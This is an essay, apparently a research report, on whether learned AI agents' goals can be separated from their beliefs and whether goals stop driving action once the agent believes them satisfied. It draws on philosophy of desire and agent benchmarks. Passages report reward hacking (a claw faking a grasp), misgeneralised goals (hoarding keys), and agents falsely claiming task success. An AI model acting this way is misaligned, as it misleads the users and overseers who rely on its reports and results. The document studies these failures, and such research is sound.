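# Whether learned agents' goals can be separated from their beliefs and lose force once satisfied

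## Beliefs, goals and what it is for a goal to be satisfied

In the sense shared by philosophy and computer science, an agent is a system that acts on goals in light of its beliefs. Suppose someone tells a household robot to put a cup on a table. The robot carries the cup across the room, lets go, and comes to believe from its camera images that the cup is on the table. Most people would expect it to stop then, since as far as it can tell, there is nothing left to do. They would expect this even if the belief were wrong, say because the cup had rolled off the far edge while the robot's arm blocked the view.

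Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, count knowing when a task is done among the hardest challenges in robotics. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, describe an earlier Google DeepMind model that does the high-level reasoning for a robot. It judges from several camera views whether the task "put the blue pen into the black pen holder" is complete, and the robot tries again or moves on to the next step depending on such a judgement. By Google's own figures, ER 2 finds the video frame in which the decisive event happens with 91.3% accuracy, but it sorts frames into five levels of progress correctly only 57.4% of the time. These figures measure how accurately the model judges completion, not what a robot does after the judgement.

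The expectation that the cup robot will stop depends on four assumptions. The first is that the robot's goal concerns where the cup is and not, for example, how the arm moves. A robot with the goal of going through a placing motion would be finished even if the cup were on the floor. The second is that getting the cup there once is enough. The third is that the belief that the cup is there reaches whatever selects the robot's movements, in a form that can affect them. The fourth is that no other goal gives the robot a reason to keep handling the cup. An engineer who wrote the robot's program by hand could check each assumption by reading it, but a robot that learned its behaviour has no such program to read.

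### What training puts into an agent

Here, a *belief* is a state that represents how things are and guides action accordingly. A *goal* is a state that represents an outcome and drives action towards it. Philosophers usually call this a "desire", and they disagree about what a desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes theories that tie desire to pleasure, to seeming good, to attention or to learning from reward, but the most widely held theory ties it to action. In its usual form, this theory says that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. The definition therefore already involves belief, since a desire without beliefs about how to achieve it would not favour any particular action. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, a philosophical paper on machine agency, repeats a popular metaphor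 in which beliefs are the map and desires are the destination, so improving the map cannot provide a destination.

A *policy* is the mapping from what an agent observes to what it does. Anything that acts on observations has one, even a table that pairs each camera image with a motor command. Whether a policy contains beliefs or goals is a separate question. A *learned agent* is a system that got its policy from training rather than from a programmer.

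A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output using a long list of adjustable numbers, its *weights*. The values it computes along the way for each input are its *internal activity*. Training a language model has roughly two stages. In the first, the network predicts each next word in a very large body of text, and after each batch of predictions an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make the right words slightly more likely. In the second, called reinforcement learning, the model answers questions or attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the results, and the procedure adjusts the weights towards whatever behaviour scored well. The score is the *reward*. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) assume the same sequence when they reason about far more capable systems. Training produces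 a policy without anyone writing a goal such as "the cup should be on the table" into the weights.

Two cases that Ngo and colleagues retell make it doubtful that a policy's goal must be whatever it was rewarded for. In one, people scored a policy on grabbing a ball with a claw, and the policy learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera so that it only looked like a grasp. This is *reward hacking*, getting a high training score without doing the intended task. In the other, the reward came from opening boxes, each of which needed a key, and during training there were always more boxes than keys. When researchers reversed the proportions, the policy went on competently collecting keys that it had no boxes for. A goal of having keys fits that behaviour better than the rewarded goal of opening boxes.

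Some agents have parts whose names suggest beliefs or goals. A *model-based* agent learns to predict what its actions would lead to and uses those predictions to choose. A *model-free* agent learns to choose actions directly, with no predictive component built in. PlaNet, a model-based agent that Ngo and colleagues use as their illustration, learns separate models of the current state, the results of actions and the reward, and it searches for action sequences with high predicted reward. A single model-free network might have learned something equivalent, spread through its weights and activity, but Ngo and colleagues leave open how far existing networks have done so.

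Such an agent's *world model* is the part, if there is one, that represents the agent's surroundings and predicts what follows from actions. The engineering literature uses the term more loosely. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) describes world models as trained on observed transitions to predict future states and rewards. Rewards are the nearest thing to a goal, so this usage includes them in something that sounds like pure belief. Here the term covers only the surroundings, not rewards.

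### Being satisfied and seeming satisfied

*Satisfaction* is the fact that the wanted outcome obtains, whether or not the agent knows it. The outcome can need careful specification. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Nora wants tea, and it matters whether she wants to have a cup or drink one, and whether she wants it soon or some day. The cup robot raises similar questions, such as whether the outcome counts if the cup is upside down or if it lasts only half a second. *Believed satisfaction* is the agent's belief that the outcome obtains, whether or not it does. *Cancellation* is a goal's ceasing to drive action because the agent believes it satisfied. On this definition, the fact affects cancellation only through the belief. Since the outcome may or may not obtain, and the agent may or may not believe that it does, there are four cases.

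| Is the cup on the table? | Does the robot believe so? | What the robot does, if cancellation works |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stops, with the job done |
| Yes | No | Carries on with a finished job |
| No | Yes | Stops, with the job undone |
| No | No | Keeps working |

The apparent beliefs of current systems often differ from the facts. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 household tasks in simulated homes. The models saw only first-person images, got no signal that an action had worked, and had to end each task with a report, which the experimenters checked against the simulation's hidden state. A model might switch on a lamp as instructed and then never report that it had finished. InternVL3.5-38B, an open model, ran out of steps without reporting in 201 of the 399 episodes where it achieved the required state, mostly issuing navigation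 commands. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 4 episodes. Other models made the opposite error. Claude Sonnet 4's report contradicted the hidden state in 69.9% of episodes, and GPT-5.4's did in 54.0%.

We can't yet place these results in the table, because they don't show what the model believed. When InternVL3.5-38B kept walking around after success, it may have failed to notice that the lamp was on, in which case it didn't believe the goal was satisfied and cancellation wasn't tested. Or it may have registered that the lamp was on without this affecting what it did next, in which case cancellation failed. The false reports are also ambiguous. Between 65% and 88% of false claims of success came when the model had made no progress, and Chen and colleagues allow that a model may misjudge the situation or may use the report as a default way out. They state that they score reports and do not infer inner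 belief.

The same problem arises with agents that work through text and software. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that claim success when they have failed, for instance by announcing a refund that the database has no record of. In simulated customer service, such false claims made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. On a second benchmark, of the 1,879 failed runs that ended with an explicit verdict, 1,425 ended with "success". That count excludes two agent designs because they wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome. A message that never varies is no evidence of belief, and even a message that varies doesn't establish that the agent believes it.

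*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines *premature termination* as stopping before the required end conditions hold, and *termination miss* as continuing to reason or call tools after giving the final answer. It interprets a termination miss as a failure to recognise completion. That may be right, but an agent that has just given its final answer could plausibly have believed it was done and still not stopped. Deciding between these explanations would require evidence of the agent's beliefs that is independent of its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) attempts to get such evidence for a language model moving about a grid. Because the agent can miss its goal while acting sensibly on a mistaken map, the study decodes the map from the model's internal activity and judges the moves against it.

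### Goals that end and goals that do not

Even if we know the robot's beliefs, whether it should stop depends on what kind of goal it has. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) uses temporal logic to classify the goals that programmers give to software agents. An *achievement goal* for a state φ is ◇φ, "φ holds at some point". A *maintenance goal* is □φ, "φ holds always". Since preventing every lapse is hard, the paper implements a weaker form, □(¬φ → ◇φ), which means that whenever φ fails, it holds again later. The paper's agent drops an achievement goal permanently once it believes φ. It suspends a maintenance goal while it believes φ, and reactivates the goal when it comes to believe that φ no longer holds.

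So if the cat knocks the cup off the table an hour later, a robot with the achievement goal has no reason to move, while a robot with the maintenance goal should go and fetch the cup. Before the cat arrived, the two robots behaved alike. There are also *open-ended goals*, to have ever more of something, which no state of the world fully satisfies. The standard example, which *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* also uses, is "maximize the number of paper clips". A robot with the goal of having as many cups on the table as possible would keep adding cups after the first. Only an achievement goal should permanently stop driving behavior once it is satisfied, and the English instruction "put the cup on the table" does not guarantee that training produced one. A robot that keeps going may therefore be working properly but pursuing a different goal.

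A thermostat is a simple example of how a goal can stop producing action once it is satisfied. Let *r* be the target temperature and *y* the thermometer's reading, and suppose that while the room is too cold, the heater's output is proportional to the gap, *u* = *k*(*r* − *y*). If the target is 20 degrees and the reading is 17, the gap is 3 and the heater runs. As the room warms, the gap shrinks, and at a reading of 20 the output is zero. The target is still 20, so the heater starts again if an open window cools the room. Keeping the room at 20 degrees is therefore a simple maintenance goal.

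A thermostat responds to the gap between its target and its thermometer's reading. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* describes a thermostat whose thermometer sits in direct sunlight, so it turns on the air conditioning even though the room is, on average, cooler than the target. One could say that the thermostat is acting on a false belief about the room. The paper instead holds that it has no desire about the room, only a desire to switch on the cooling when the reading crosses a threshold, and so has made no mistake. The wiring is the same under both descriptions, but they differ on what the goal concerns and therefore on whether it is satisfied.

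### Three questions that are easy to run together

Three questions about beliefs and goals need separate answers, since settling one leaves the other two open. The first is whether beliefs and goals are different kinds of state. Philosophers who think so often appeal to *direction of fit*, the idea that a belief should match the world, whereas the world should match a goal. The second is whether a given network stores its beliefs and goals separately, so that someone could change either without changing the other, a property called *separability*. The third is whether believing that its goal is satisfied stops the agent from acting.

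An electric kettle switches off when the water boils, but its target temperature isn't separate from its temperature sensor. Steam heats a disc made of two metals, which snaps into a different shape and breaks the circuit. The disc's composition determines the temperature at which it snaps, and the disc is also the sensor, so the only way to change the target is to change the sensor. Similarly, a network trained to control the heating in a house where nobody ever changes the thermostat setting may learn to heat when the reading is low without storing a target of 20 degrees anywhere that an engineer could change to 18.

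Beliefs and desires can be different kinds of state without being stored in separate places. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* bases its whole argument on the contrast between them, but grants that nobody could clearly tell believing from desiring on a brain scan. A theorem of the statistician Leonard Savage shows that if an agent's choices obey certain axioms of rationality, some set of beliefs and a utility function (a number for how good each outcome is) would together produce those choices. *General agents contain world models* (2025) observes that this leaves open what, if anything, the agent has learned about how its environment works. The agent may not contain separate beliefs and utilities, even though the theorem describes its choices using both.

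Goals and beliefs can also be stored separately without being different kinds of state. Some philosophers hold that desiring something is just believing it to be good. On this view, the cup robot has one belief that a cup on the table would be good and another that no cup is there yet. A designer who agreed could still keep the two beliefs in separate files, edit each independently, and program the arm to stop once the second belief changed.

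An agent can store its beliefs and goals separately and still keep acting on a goal it believes is satisfied. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues define a variant of the achievement goal that makes the agent finish the plan it has begun, even if it comes to believe halfway through that it has already succeeded. Suppose a robot of this design has the goal of getting a cup onto the table, and a child puts the cup there while the robot is crossing the room. The robot sees the cup and believes it is on the table, but still carries out the remaining steps of its plan.

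These questions matter in practice partly because an agent that does not stop when it has finished wastes effort and may disturb what it has just put right. They also matter for drives that developers never intended, such as a drive to score well that leads a model to cheat. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a proposal from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests weakening some of these drives by giving the model what it wants, much as a meal reduces hunger. For that to work through belief, the model has to believe that it has really been given what it wants, and that belief has to weaken the drive. The drive also has to be one that can be satisfied. Hunger can be satisfied for a few hours at a time, which makes it more like the thermostat than the errand with a cup.

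## Whether beliefs and goals are two kinds of state

The usual reason for treating beliefs and goals as different kinds of state goes back to David Hume, who argued around 1740 that a belief on its own never moves anyone to act. His modern followers defend a tidier version, best known from Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). If the Humeans are right, the cup robot could have a quite different goal while keeping all its beliefs about the room. Other philosophers, and some neuroscientists and AI researchers, think describing the world and directing action are harder to separate. These views also differ over what should happen when the robot comes to believe the cup is on the table.

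### The Humean case

Humeans hold that belief and desire are *distinct existences*, so having one never guarantees having the other. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, gives the example of someone who learns that the building is on fire and immediately wants to get out. A Humean can grant that hardly anyone could believe this without wanting to leave, but would still count the belief and the desire as two states because a person could in principle have the first without the second.

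It seems to follow that any belief can go with any desire. An arsonist and a firefighter may agree on every fact about the fire but want different things. Such combinations need only be possible, not sensible or common. In later work Smith argued that rational agents come to desire whatever they believe they would desire if they were fully rational. Holton (2009) points out in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation* that belief and desire remain distinct even on this view, because an irrational agent could have the belief and lack the desire.

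Humeans also hold that action requires both a belief and a desire. Holton's example is a man who keeps standing on your foot. His reason is a desire to hurt you together with a belief that this hurts, and neither would explain his behaviour without the other. Neil Sinhababu defends a stronger version. He holds that action requires no other mental state, and that reasoning can change a desire only if some desire was among its premises. On this view, new information can redirect an agent's efforts, but reasoning from information alone can't give it a new goal.

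Most of the dispute has been about whether action needs a desire. Kant thought that judging an act to be right could move someone by itself. Holton adds that intentions also seem to motivate, though they are under our control in a way that desires are not. A Humean could answer by counting whatever moves an agent as a desire, but that would make it true by definition that action needs one. Philip Pettit, replying to Smith in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), concluded that Smith's arguments did not settle the issue in the Humeans' favour.

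This dispute matters less for learned agents, because this report defines a goal as a state that drives action. The claim that any belief can go with any desire matters more. It is the closest claim to separability in this literature, but it is weaker. Even if some agent could have the robot's beliefs and different goals, it might be impossible to change this robot's goals without changing its beliefs.

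### What gives way when the world does not match

The contrast that philosophers call direction of fit comes from a story Elizabeth Anscombe told in 1957. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain exactly the same words. If butter is on the man's list but he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list wouldn't correct it. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record.

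Smith tried to replace the story with a definition that doesn't use "mistake" or "should". His 1994 book, *The Moral Problem*, distinguishes the two states by how they respond to a perception that *p* is not so. A belief that *p* tends to go out of existence, while a desire that *p* tends to endure and to dispose its owner to bring *p* about. The definition could apply to a robot whose camera shows an empty table. Its belief that the cup is there should disappear, while its goal of having the cup there should remain and start the arm moving. Smith also concluded that no single state could be both a belief and a desire, since the same perception would have to remove it and leave it in place.

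Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, object to the role of perception in this definition. If perceiving that the cup is missing includes believing that it is missing, then the definition uses belief to explain belief. If the perception is only an appearance, the definition wrongly excludes some beliefs. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Desires don't always fit the definition either. Sobel and Copp describe a fan who sincerely wants the 49ers to win until they start losing. Law cites Amartya Sen's report that Indian women rated their health higher than men did, although it was no better. Sen attributed this to the women having adjusted to worse care.

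Law rejects the reply that a tendency need not always show itself, just as sugar remains soluble even if it fails to dissolve in water that is already full of sugar. A teacher draws two lines of equal length, then adds the arrowheads that make them look unequal. Her belief that they are equal doesn't weaken, and nothing suggests that it has a tendency to weaken that something is holding back.

Lloyd Humberstone didn't think that Smith was trying to analyse the concept of belief, so circularity worried him less. He explained the difference between belief and desire by a person's background intentions. Roughly, someone who believes *p* intends not to believe it if it is false, and someone who desires *p* intends that it should become true. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, argues that this account runs into a problem similar to Smith's. The account would also be hard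 to apply to the cup robot, which may have no intentions about its own beliefs.

Gregory's alternative is explicitly normative. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, explains that on this account a state is a desire that P if, when P is false, the state gives its owner a subjective reason to make P true. Sobel and Copp had already objected to accounts of this sort. They agree that beliefs and desires are judged by different standards, but they argue that this is because the two already differ in some other way, and that this other difference needs explaining. They suggest that each state has many roles in an agent's thinking and that no single test separates them. This view is less simple, but it is probably more useful for trained networks, where an internal state might play most of the roles of a goal but not all of them.

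All these accounts concern a mismatch, and they leave fairly open what happens when the camera shows the cup where it should be. Under Smith's definition, the goal could then stay but do nothing, or it could disappear. Gregory's definition guarantees a reason to act only if the cup is not on the table, so once the cup is there, a robot could still have the goal in this sense but have no reason from it to move its arm.

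### Desire as a kind of belief

Some philosophers accept that there are two roles to fill but deny that they require two kinds of state. If desire is a kind of belief, these philosophers have to say which belief it is, and the obvious candidates have counterexamples. Someone can crave gin without believing they ought to drink it. Someone can also want something without believing they will be happy when it happens. The philosopher J. Gosling described an ailing parent who gives up pleasures so that the children can have an expensive education after the parent's death. The parent wants them to flourish but doesn't expect to be alive to enjoy it or even find out.

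David Lewis tried to refute a whole family of these theories with decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice. Write *C*(*X*) for an agent's confidence that *X* is true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *V*(*A*) for how strongly it wants *A*. Let *G* be the claim that *A* would be good. Lewis's target is the thesis that *V*(*A*) = *C*(*G*) in every rational state of mind. He adds two standard assumptions:

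- When a rational agent learns something, its new confidence in any claim equals its old confidence in that claim on the supposition of what it has learned.
- *V*(*A*) is the average value of the specific ways in which *A* could come about, weighted by how likely each would be if *A* were true. Learning a fact changes the weights but not the values.

Suppose the robot is 50% confident that the cup is on the table (*A*) and 50% confident that its being there would be good (*G*), and treats these as unrelated. The four combinations then have a probability of one quarter each, and the thesis sets *V*(*A*) at one half. The owner then truthfully tells the robot that at least one of the two claims is true. This rules out only the combination in which both are false. The other three now have a probability of one third each, so *C*(*G*) rises to two thirds. But the two combinations in which the cup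 is on the table are still equally likely, so *V*(*A*) is still one half, and the thesis fails. It also fails if the robot treats the claims as related, because learning *A* then changes *C*(*G*) but not *V*(*A*).

Huw Price replied that the thesis should match how much an agent wants *A* to its confidence that *A* is good on the supposition that *A* is true. In the example, that confidence is one half both before and after the owner speaks, so the contradiction doesn't arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other attempts to formulate the thesis so that it avoids the contradiction. It also reports John Broome's argument that decision theory may not formalise the right things to support conclusions about goodness, and describes a theory on which a desire is an appearance of goodness. Lewis's argument does not apply to appearances, so it rules out only the simplest version of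 the idea that desires are beliefs.

A rat seems to want to get away from a cat without having any notion of goodness, which is another, non-mathematical difficulty for the idea that wanting something means believing it is good. A network that steers towards some outcome could easily lack that notion too.

If a goal is a belief that something would be good, then learning that the cup is on the table gives the robot no reason to drop the goal. Lewis's assumptions imply this, since learning *A* leaves *V*(*A*) unchanged. But once the cup is on the table in every possibility that the robot still takes seriously, no action can have the advantage of putting it there, so the robot stops.

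### States that describe and direct at once

Philosophers call a state with both directions of fit a *besire*. The usual candidates are moral judgements, such as the judgement that racism is wrong, which looks like a belief but also seems to motivate the person who makes it. Smith called such states incoherent because the same perception would have to both remove the state, as it would a belief, and leave it in place, as it would a desire. Holton thinks that this mixes up two contents. Someone who judges that racism is wrong believes that it is wrong and wants there to be less of it, so no one perception has to do both. In Holton's view, Smith can then object only that besires are unnecessary, since they explain nothing that a belief and a desire don't already explain. That objection is weaker for learned agents, because a single state that does both jobs might well be simpler for training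 to produce.

Law argues that a state could have both directions of fit even with a single content. Suppose someone offers you a vast sum to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and you manage to believe it. You have evidence against the belief and a financial reason to keep it, but these don't contradict each other because they are different sorts of reason. This is a fair answer to the claim that the two directions impose incompatible norms. But the belief doesn't move you to make pixies march along the wall, so the example doesn't give us one state that both registers an outcome and drives action towards it.

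The two versions have different implications for an agent that believes its goal is met. A besire with two contents works much like a belief and a desire held together. Someone who came to think that racism had ended would still judge it wrong but would have nothing left to do about it. With one content, if the state that represents the cup as on the table also drives the robot to put it there, believing the goal satisfied can't switch off the drive.

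Ruth Millikan proposed a simpler kind of state that both describes the world and directs action, which she called a *pushmi-pullyu representation* after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A hen's food call marks where the food is and brings her chicks to it, and a honeybee's dance indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees there. Millikan considers such signals more basic than separate beliefs and desires, which an animal can use only if it can also combine them.

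With a signal of this kind, action ends when the signal ends. If the hen goes on calling after the chicks have reached the food, the call doesn't reflect their arrival. A learned policy might work similarly. The policy that kept collecting useless keys may have had an internal state that became active at the sight of a key and moved the policy towards it, without representing how many keys would be enough. If so, a belief that it already had plenty would have made no difference. Its behaviour alone can't confirm this, since a goal of having keys would produce the same collecting.

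### Goals as predictions

Active inference, a theory from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, comes close to accepting the besire with one content. On this theory, an agent continually predicts what it will sense and tries to reduce *prediction error*, the gap between the prediction and what it actually senses. It can do this through perception, by revising the prediction, or through action, by changing the world to match the prediction. Wanting your arm to be raised would then mean predicting that it is raised and moving it until the prediction is true.

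A simple formula shows the consequence. Let *o* be what the agent observes and *g* the prediction that serves as its goal. The agent forms an estimate *m* = *wo* + (1 − *w*)*g*, where *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far it trusts its senses. The remaining error is

*o* − *m* = (1 − *w*)(*o* − *g*),

and action works to shrink it. Take the heating again, with a goal of 20 degrees and a reading of 17. If *w* is 0.2, the estimate is 19.4 degrees, the error is −2.4, and the heater runs. If *w* is 1, the estimate is 17 and the error is zero, so the heater stays off in a cold room. An agent that fully trusted its senses would correct its prediction and have nothing left to act on. To act at all, it has to discount evidence that it is not yet at its goal. Accounts of bodily movement in this tradition accept the point and hold that the brain turns down the weight of signals from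 a limb that has yet to move.

This makes "believing that the goal is met" ambiguous. If the agent's belief is its estimate, then at 17 degrees it already believes that the room is nearly warm enough, and that belief helps to keep the heater on. The heater stops when the reading *o* reaches 20, because the error is then zero whatever the value of *w*. A thermometer stuck at 20 would also stop it. The agent continues to predict 20 degrees throughout, so it has a maintenance goal.

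Versions of active inference that plan ahead avoid most of this awkwardness by attaching the favoured predictions to future observations. An agent can then accept that the room is at 17 degrees now and still predict 20 degrees in an hour, so it no longer has to discount evidence about the present. But it now has one representation of the present and another of the favoured future, and these are close to an ordinary belief and an ordinary goal.

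Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) borrows from this tradition. A *goal-model* is the same type of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo admits that the idea is not fully formed, partly because he doesn't know exactly what a world model is. He contrasts goal-models with utility functions, which assign a value to every possible state of the world but typically base it only on simple features. An architect may have a rich idea of a great cathedral without knowing how to rank two failed ones. The architect keeps working towards the ideal, as a guided rocket corrects its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

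If goals and beliefs have the same form, it makes sense to measure the distance between them, and presumably correction stops when that distance reaches zero. But an agent can close the distance by changing its beliefs instead of the world. Ngo suggests that people's outermost goals are identities, such as being a good person, and that people protect these partly by avoiding evidence that might falsify them. Discounting evidence kept the agent working in the heating example, but here it lets people stop before they have achieved the goal.

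A commenter on *On Goal-Models* offers the *decision transformer* as a toy version. Researchers train a network to predict what happens in recordings of, say, Atari games. They then condition it on the player eventually winning and use the moves it predicts. The condition serves as the goal, while the learned predictions stay fixed. The commenter notes that such a system may not provide an estimate of how likely it is to reach the goal. It may pursue the goal quite competently yet lack any belief about satisfaction that could make it stop.

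### Beliefs and goals that arise together

The Humean claim that any belief can go with any desire has a counterpart in AI safety, the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. According to a 2026 objection, evolution and training shape beliefs and goals together, because they select whole agents for what they do. A worm with 302 neurons seems to have the goal of avoiding heat and cold, but it can't have the goal of getting a job, because its world model contains no jobs. On this view, selection also favours world models that can represent useful goals. Animals pursue things that tended to spread their genes, rather than representing that spread as a goal, and they perceive the world in terms suited to that pursuit.

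This is plausible as an account of which agents are likely to exist, but the worm is weak evidence against the thesis. The strong form of the thesis is only that a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of computing it, and the worm's inability to represent jobs is a difficulty in computing the goal. An agent also can't want a job unless its world model includes jobs, but including them doesn't determine whether the agent wants a job, avoids it or doesn't care.

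Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose a tighter connection between beliefs and goals. They draw on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we class different objects as cups because we can drink from all of them. In their formal version, an experience is a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Distributions that the goal ranks equally form a single *telic state*. For someone who only wants to reach the park, every route from home can belong to one telic state. If they also want coffee on the way, the routes split into those that pass the café and those that don't. The goal determines which differences the agent's description of its options includes, so the agent does not describe the options first and value them afterward.

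Studies of people and other animals partly fit this picture. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, review an experiment in which monkeys judged either the colour or the movement of the same dots, and activity in the prefrontal cortex depended on which judgement the task required. In another, people saw pictures that blended a face with a scene and earned money for correctly reporting which was stronger. Some would also get a bonus if the correct answer was, for instance, "face", whatever they reported. Their answers and their brain activity both shifted towards the category that paid. Wanting to see something made people more likely to see it, so a goal can bring about the belief that it is satisfied. These experiments show that goals influence how the brain represents things, but goals could do this even if they and beliefs were separate states.

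The proposal by Amir and colleagues also treats satisfaction unusually. In their framework, learning reduces the statistical distance between the experiences a policy produces and those the goal favours. When the distance reaches zero, the agent has no reason to change its policy but keeps acting on it. A walker who has learned a perfect policy for reaching the park keeps using it, and stops on arrival only if the favoured experiences include stopping.

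Even here, the goal only partly determines the description. Amir and colleagues assume a fixed model of the environment and set aside how the agent acquires it. A new taste for coffee changes how the walker groups the routes, but not the walker's prediction of where each route leads.

A shared origin also doesn't make beliefs and goals inseparable once training is over. PlaNet learned its separate models of the world and of reward from the same experience, but an engineer could in principle replace the reward model and keep the rest. The decision transformer is a single network trained on one set of recordings, but a user can still change the condition it plays under. Beliefs and goals would be inseparable only if one component did both jobs, as in the kettle's metal disc. A network's history of selection doesn't show whether it is built that way, because that depends on how the network stores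 what it has learned.

A shared origin does create some dependence between beliefs and goals. If the robot's goal uses its concept of a cup, then retraining that concept to also cover bowls changes the goal along with many beliefs. But the goal need not change if the robot only comes to believe that the cup is on the floor instead of the table. Training can also produce errors in a belief and a goal that cancel out. Suppose training rewards a heating system for keeping a room at 20 degrees, and its thermometer reads two degrees too high. The system can score perfectly with a stored target of 22. The target and the reading are still separate, so an engineer can correct the thermometer without changing the target, but the room will then settle at 22 degrees.

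## Whether a desire ends when its owner believes it satisfied

Many philosophers think that someone who comes to believe they have what they wanted no longer wants it. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, call this the "death of desire" principle and count it among the dogmas of the subject, meaning that philosophers often take it for granted and seldom examine it. If the principle holds for learned agents, an agent that believes its goal satisfied loses the goal, rather than keeping it inactive as a thermostat keeps its target temperature after the room reaches it.

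### The principle and its three strengths

Lauria (2017) states the principle in *The ‘Guise of the Ought-to-Be’* that a desire for *p* ceases to exist once its owner represents *p* as obtaining, for instance by believing it or seeing it. He imagines that Sam wants to see Niagara Falls and his friend Mary takes him there. While they are looking at the water, Sam says that he wants to see Niagara Falls, and Mary is baffled because he is already seeing them. Sam might want to go on seeing them, but Lauria counts that as a different desire.

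Other statements of the principle are less precise about whether the fact or the belief ends the desire. In Lauria and Deonna's example, the desire to climb Mount Etna ends as soon as one has climbed it. But someone who reached the summit in thick fog without realising it would presumably still want to climb Etna, so it must be the belief that ends the desire, as in cancellation.

The idea goes back at least to Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates argues that people desire only what they lack. When a strong man says he wants to be strong, Socrates argues, he means he wants to be strong in the future too, and he does not yet have that future strength. Lauria finds versions of the principle in Aquinas, Descartes, Hobbes, Locke and Sartre, and Anthony Kenny discussed it in *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963).

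At least three claims go under this name. Suppose that someone who wants *p* comes to believe *p*. Then one might hold any of the following:

- *Extinction*: the desire ceases to exist.
- *Dormancy*: the desire still exists, but it does not move its owner to act for as long as the belief lasts.
- *Guarding*: the desire still exists, and it moves its owner to act only if *p* seems to be under threat.

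The three kinds of goal make the cup robot act differently when the cup is on the table, the robot believes it is there, and a cat is walking towards it. If the goal is a guarding one, the robot moves the cup out of the way. If the goal is dormant, the robot waits until the cup is on the floor and then picks it up. If the goal is extinct, the robot leaves the cup on the floor. Before the cat appears, the robot stands still in all three cases. Lauria's principle is extinction, while cancellation requires only that the goal stop causing action.

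We can't tell from Sam's remark at the Falls which claim is true. If Mary asked him at the railing whether he wanted to be there, he could say yes without confusing anyone. His remark may be odd only because people usually mention what they want in order to get help with it or to explain what they are about to do. Lauria adds that it is just as odd to intend to do something while believing that one has done it. That is true, but an intention is a plan to act, so it has no obvious purpose once the act is over, while a desire might still have one.

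Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes two senses of "want": a merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get something, and being genuinely attracted to it. Sam is no longer trying to see the Falls, but his attraction to seeing them may be as strong as ever.

### What the theories of desire predict

Lauria uses the principle to choose between theories of desire. He argues that neither of the two leading theories explains why desires end, but that his own does.

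According to the evaluative theory, desiring *p* means that *p* seems good to you. Lauria objects that evaluations often survive the belief that *p* is true, and some even require it. For example, nobody can be happy that Mary is on their side without believing that she is. A defender could reply that desire is a special evaluation that ends with this belief, but would then have to explain why. Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, disagrees with Lauria on much else but accepts this point. If asking your boss for a raise seemed good before you did it, it will normally still seem good afterwards.

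Lauria's premise seems right, but it counts against the evaluative theory only if extinction is true. Graham Oddie, who defends a version of the theory, distinguishes "thin" desires from "prospective" ones. To have a thin desire for *p* is just for *p* to appear better than its absence, which it can still do when you know that *p* is so. A prospective desire is a thin desire plus some uncertainty about whether *p* is or will be the case, and Oddie holds that only prospective desires lead to action. His view comes close to dormancy. Pineda-Oliva objects that it makes the principle true by definition, and that someone choosing between two things they dislike can prefer one without desiring it. The first objection is fair if the question is why desires cease to exist. But there is a good reason, apart from the definition, for a thin desire to stop producing action. If *p* holds whatever you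 do, nothing you do can improve matters as far as *p* is concerned.

The motivational theory looks better placed, since it defines desire by action. On Robert Stalnaker's 1984 definition, an agent desires that *P* if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring *P* about in a world where its beliefs were true. If the agent already believes *P*, then *P* is true in every such world, so whether the agent still desires *P* depends on what "bring about" means. If an action brings *P* about whenever *P* holds afterwards, then almost any action counts, including standing still, and the agent desires nearly everything it believes will last, which Stalnaker can't have meant. If an action brings *P* about only when *P* would otherwise have been false, then no action counts as long as *P* is secure, and the agent has nothing to be disposed to do.

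On that second reading, a desire does seem to end when its owner believes it satisfied, but there are two complications. The first concerns beliefs about the future. At eleven o'clock the robot may believe that its goal of having the cup on the table at noon will be met, because it is about to put the cup there. It still has to act, since the cup won't get there otherwise. So the belief that ends action must be that *p* will hold whether or not the agent acts, not just that *p* will come true.

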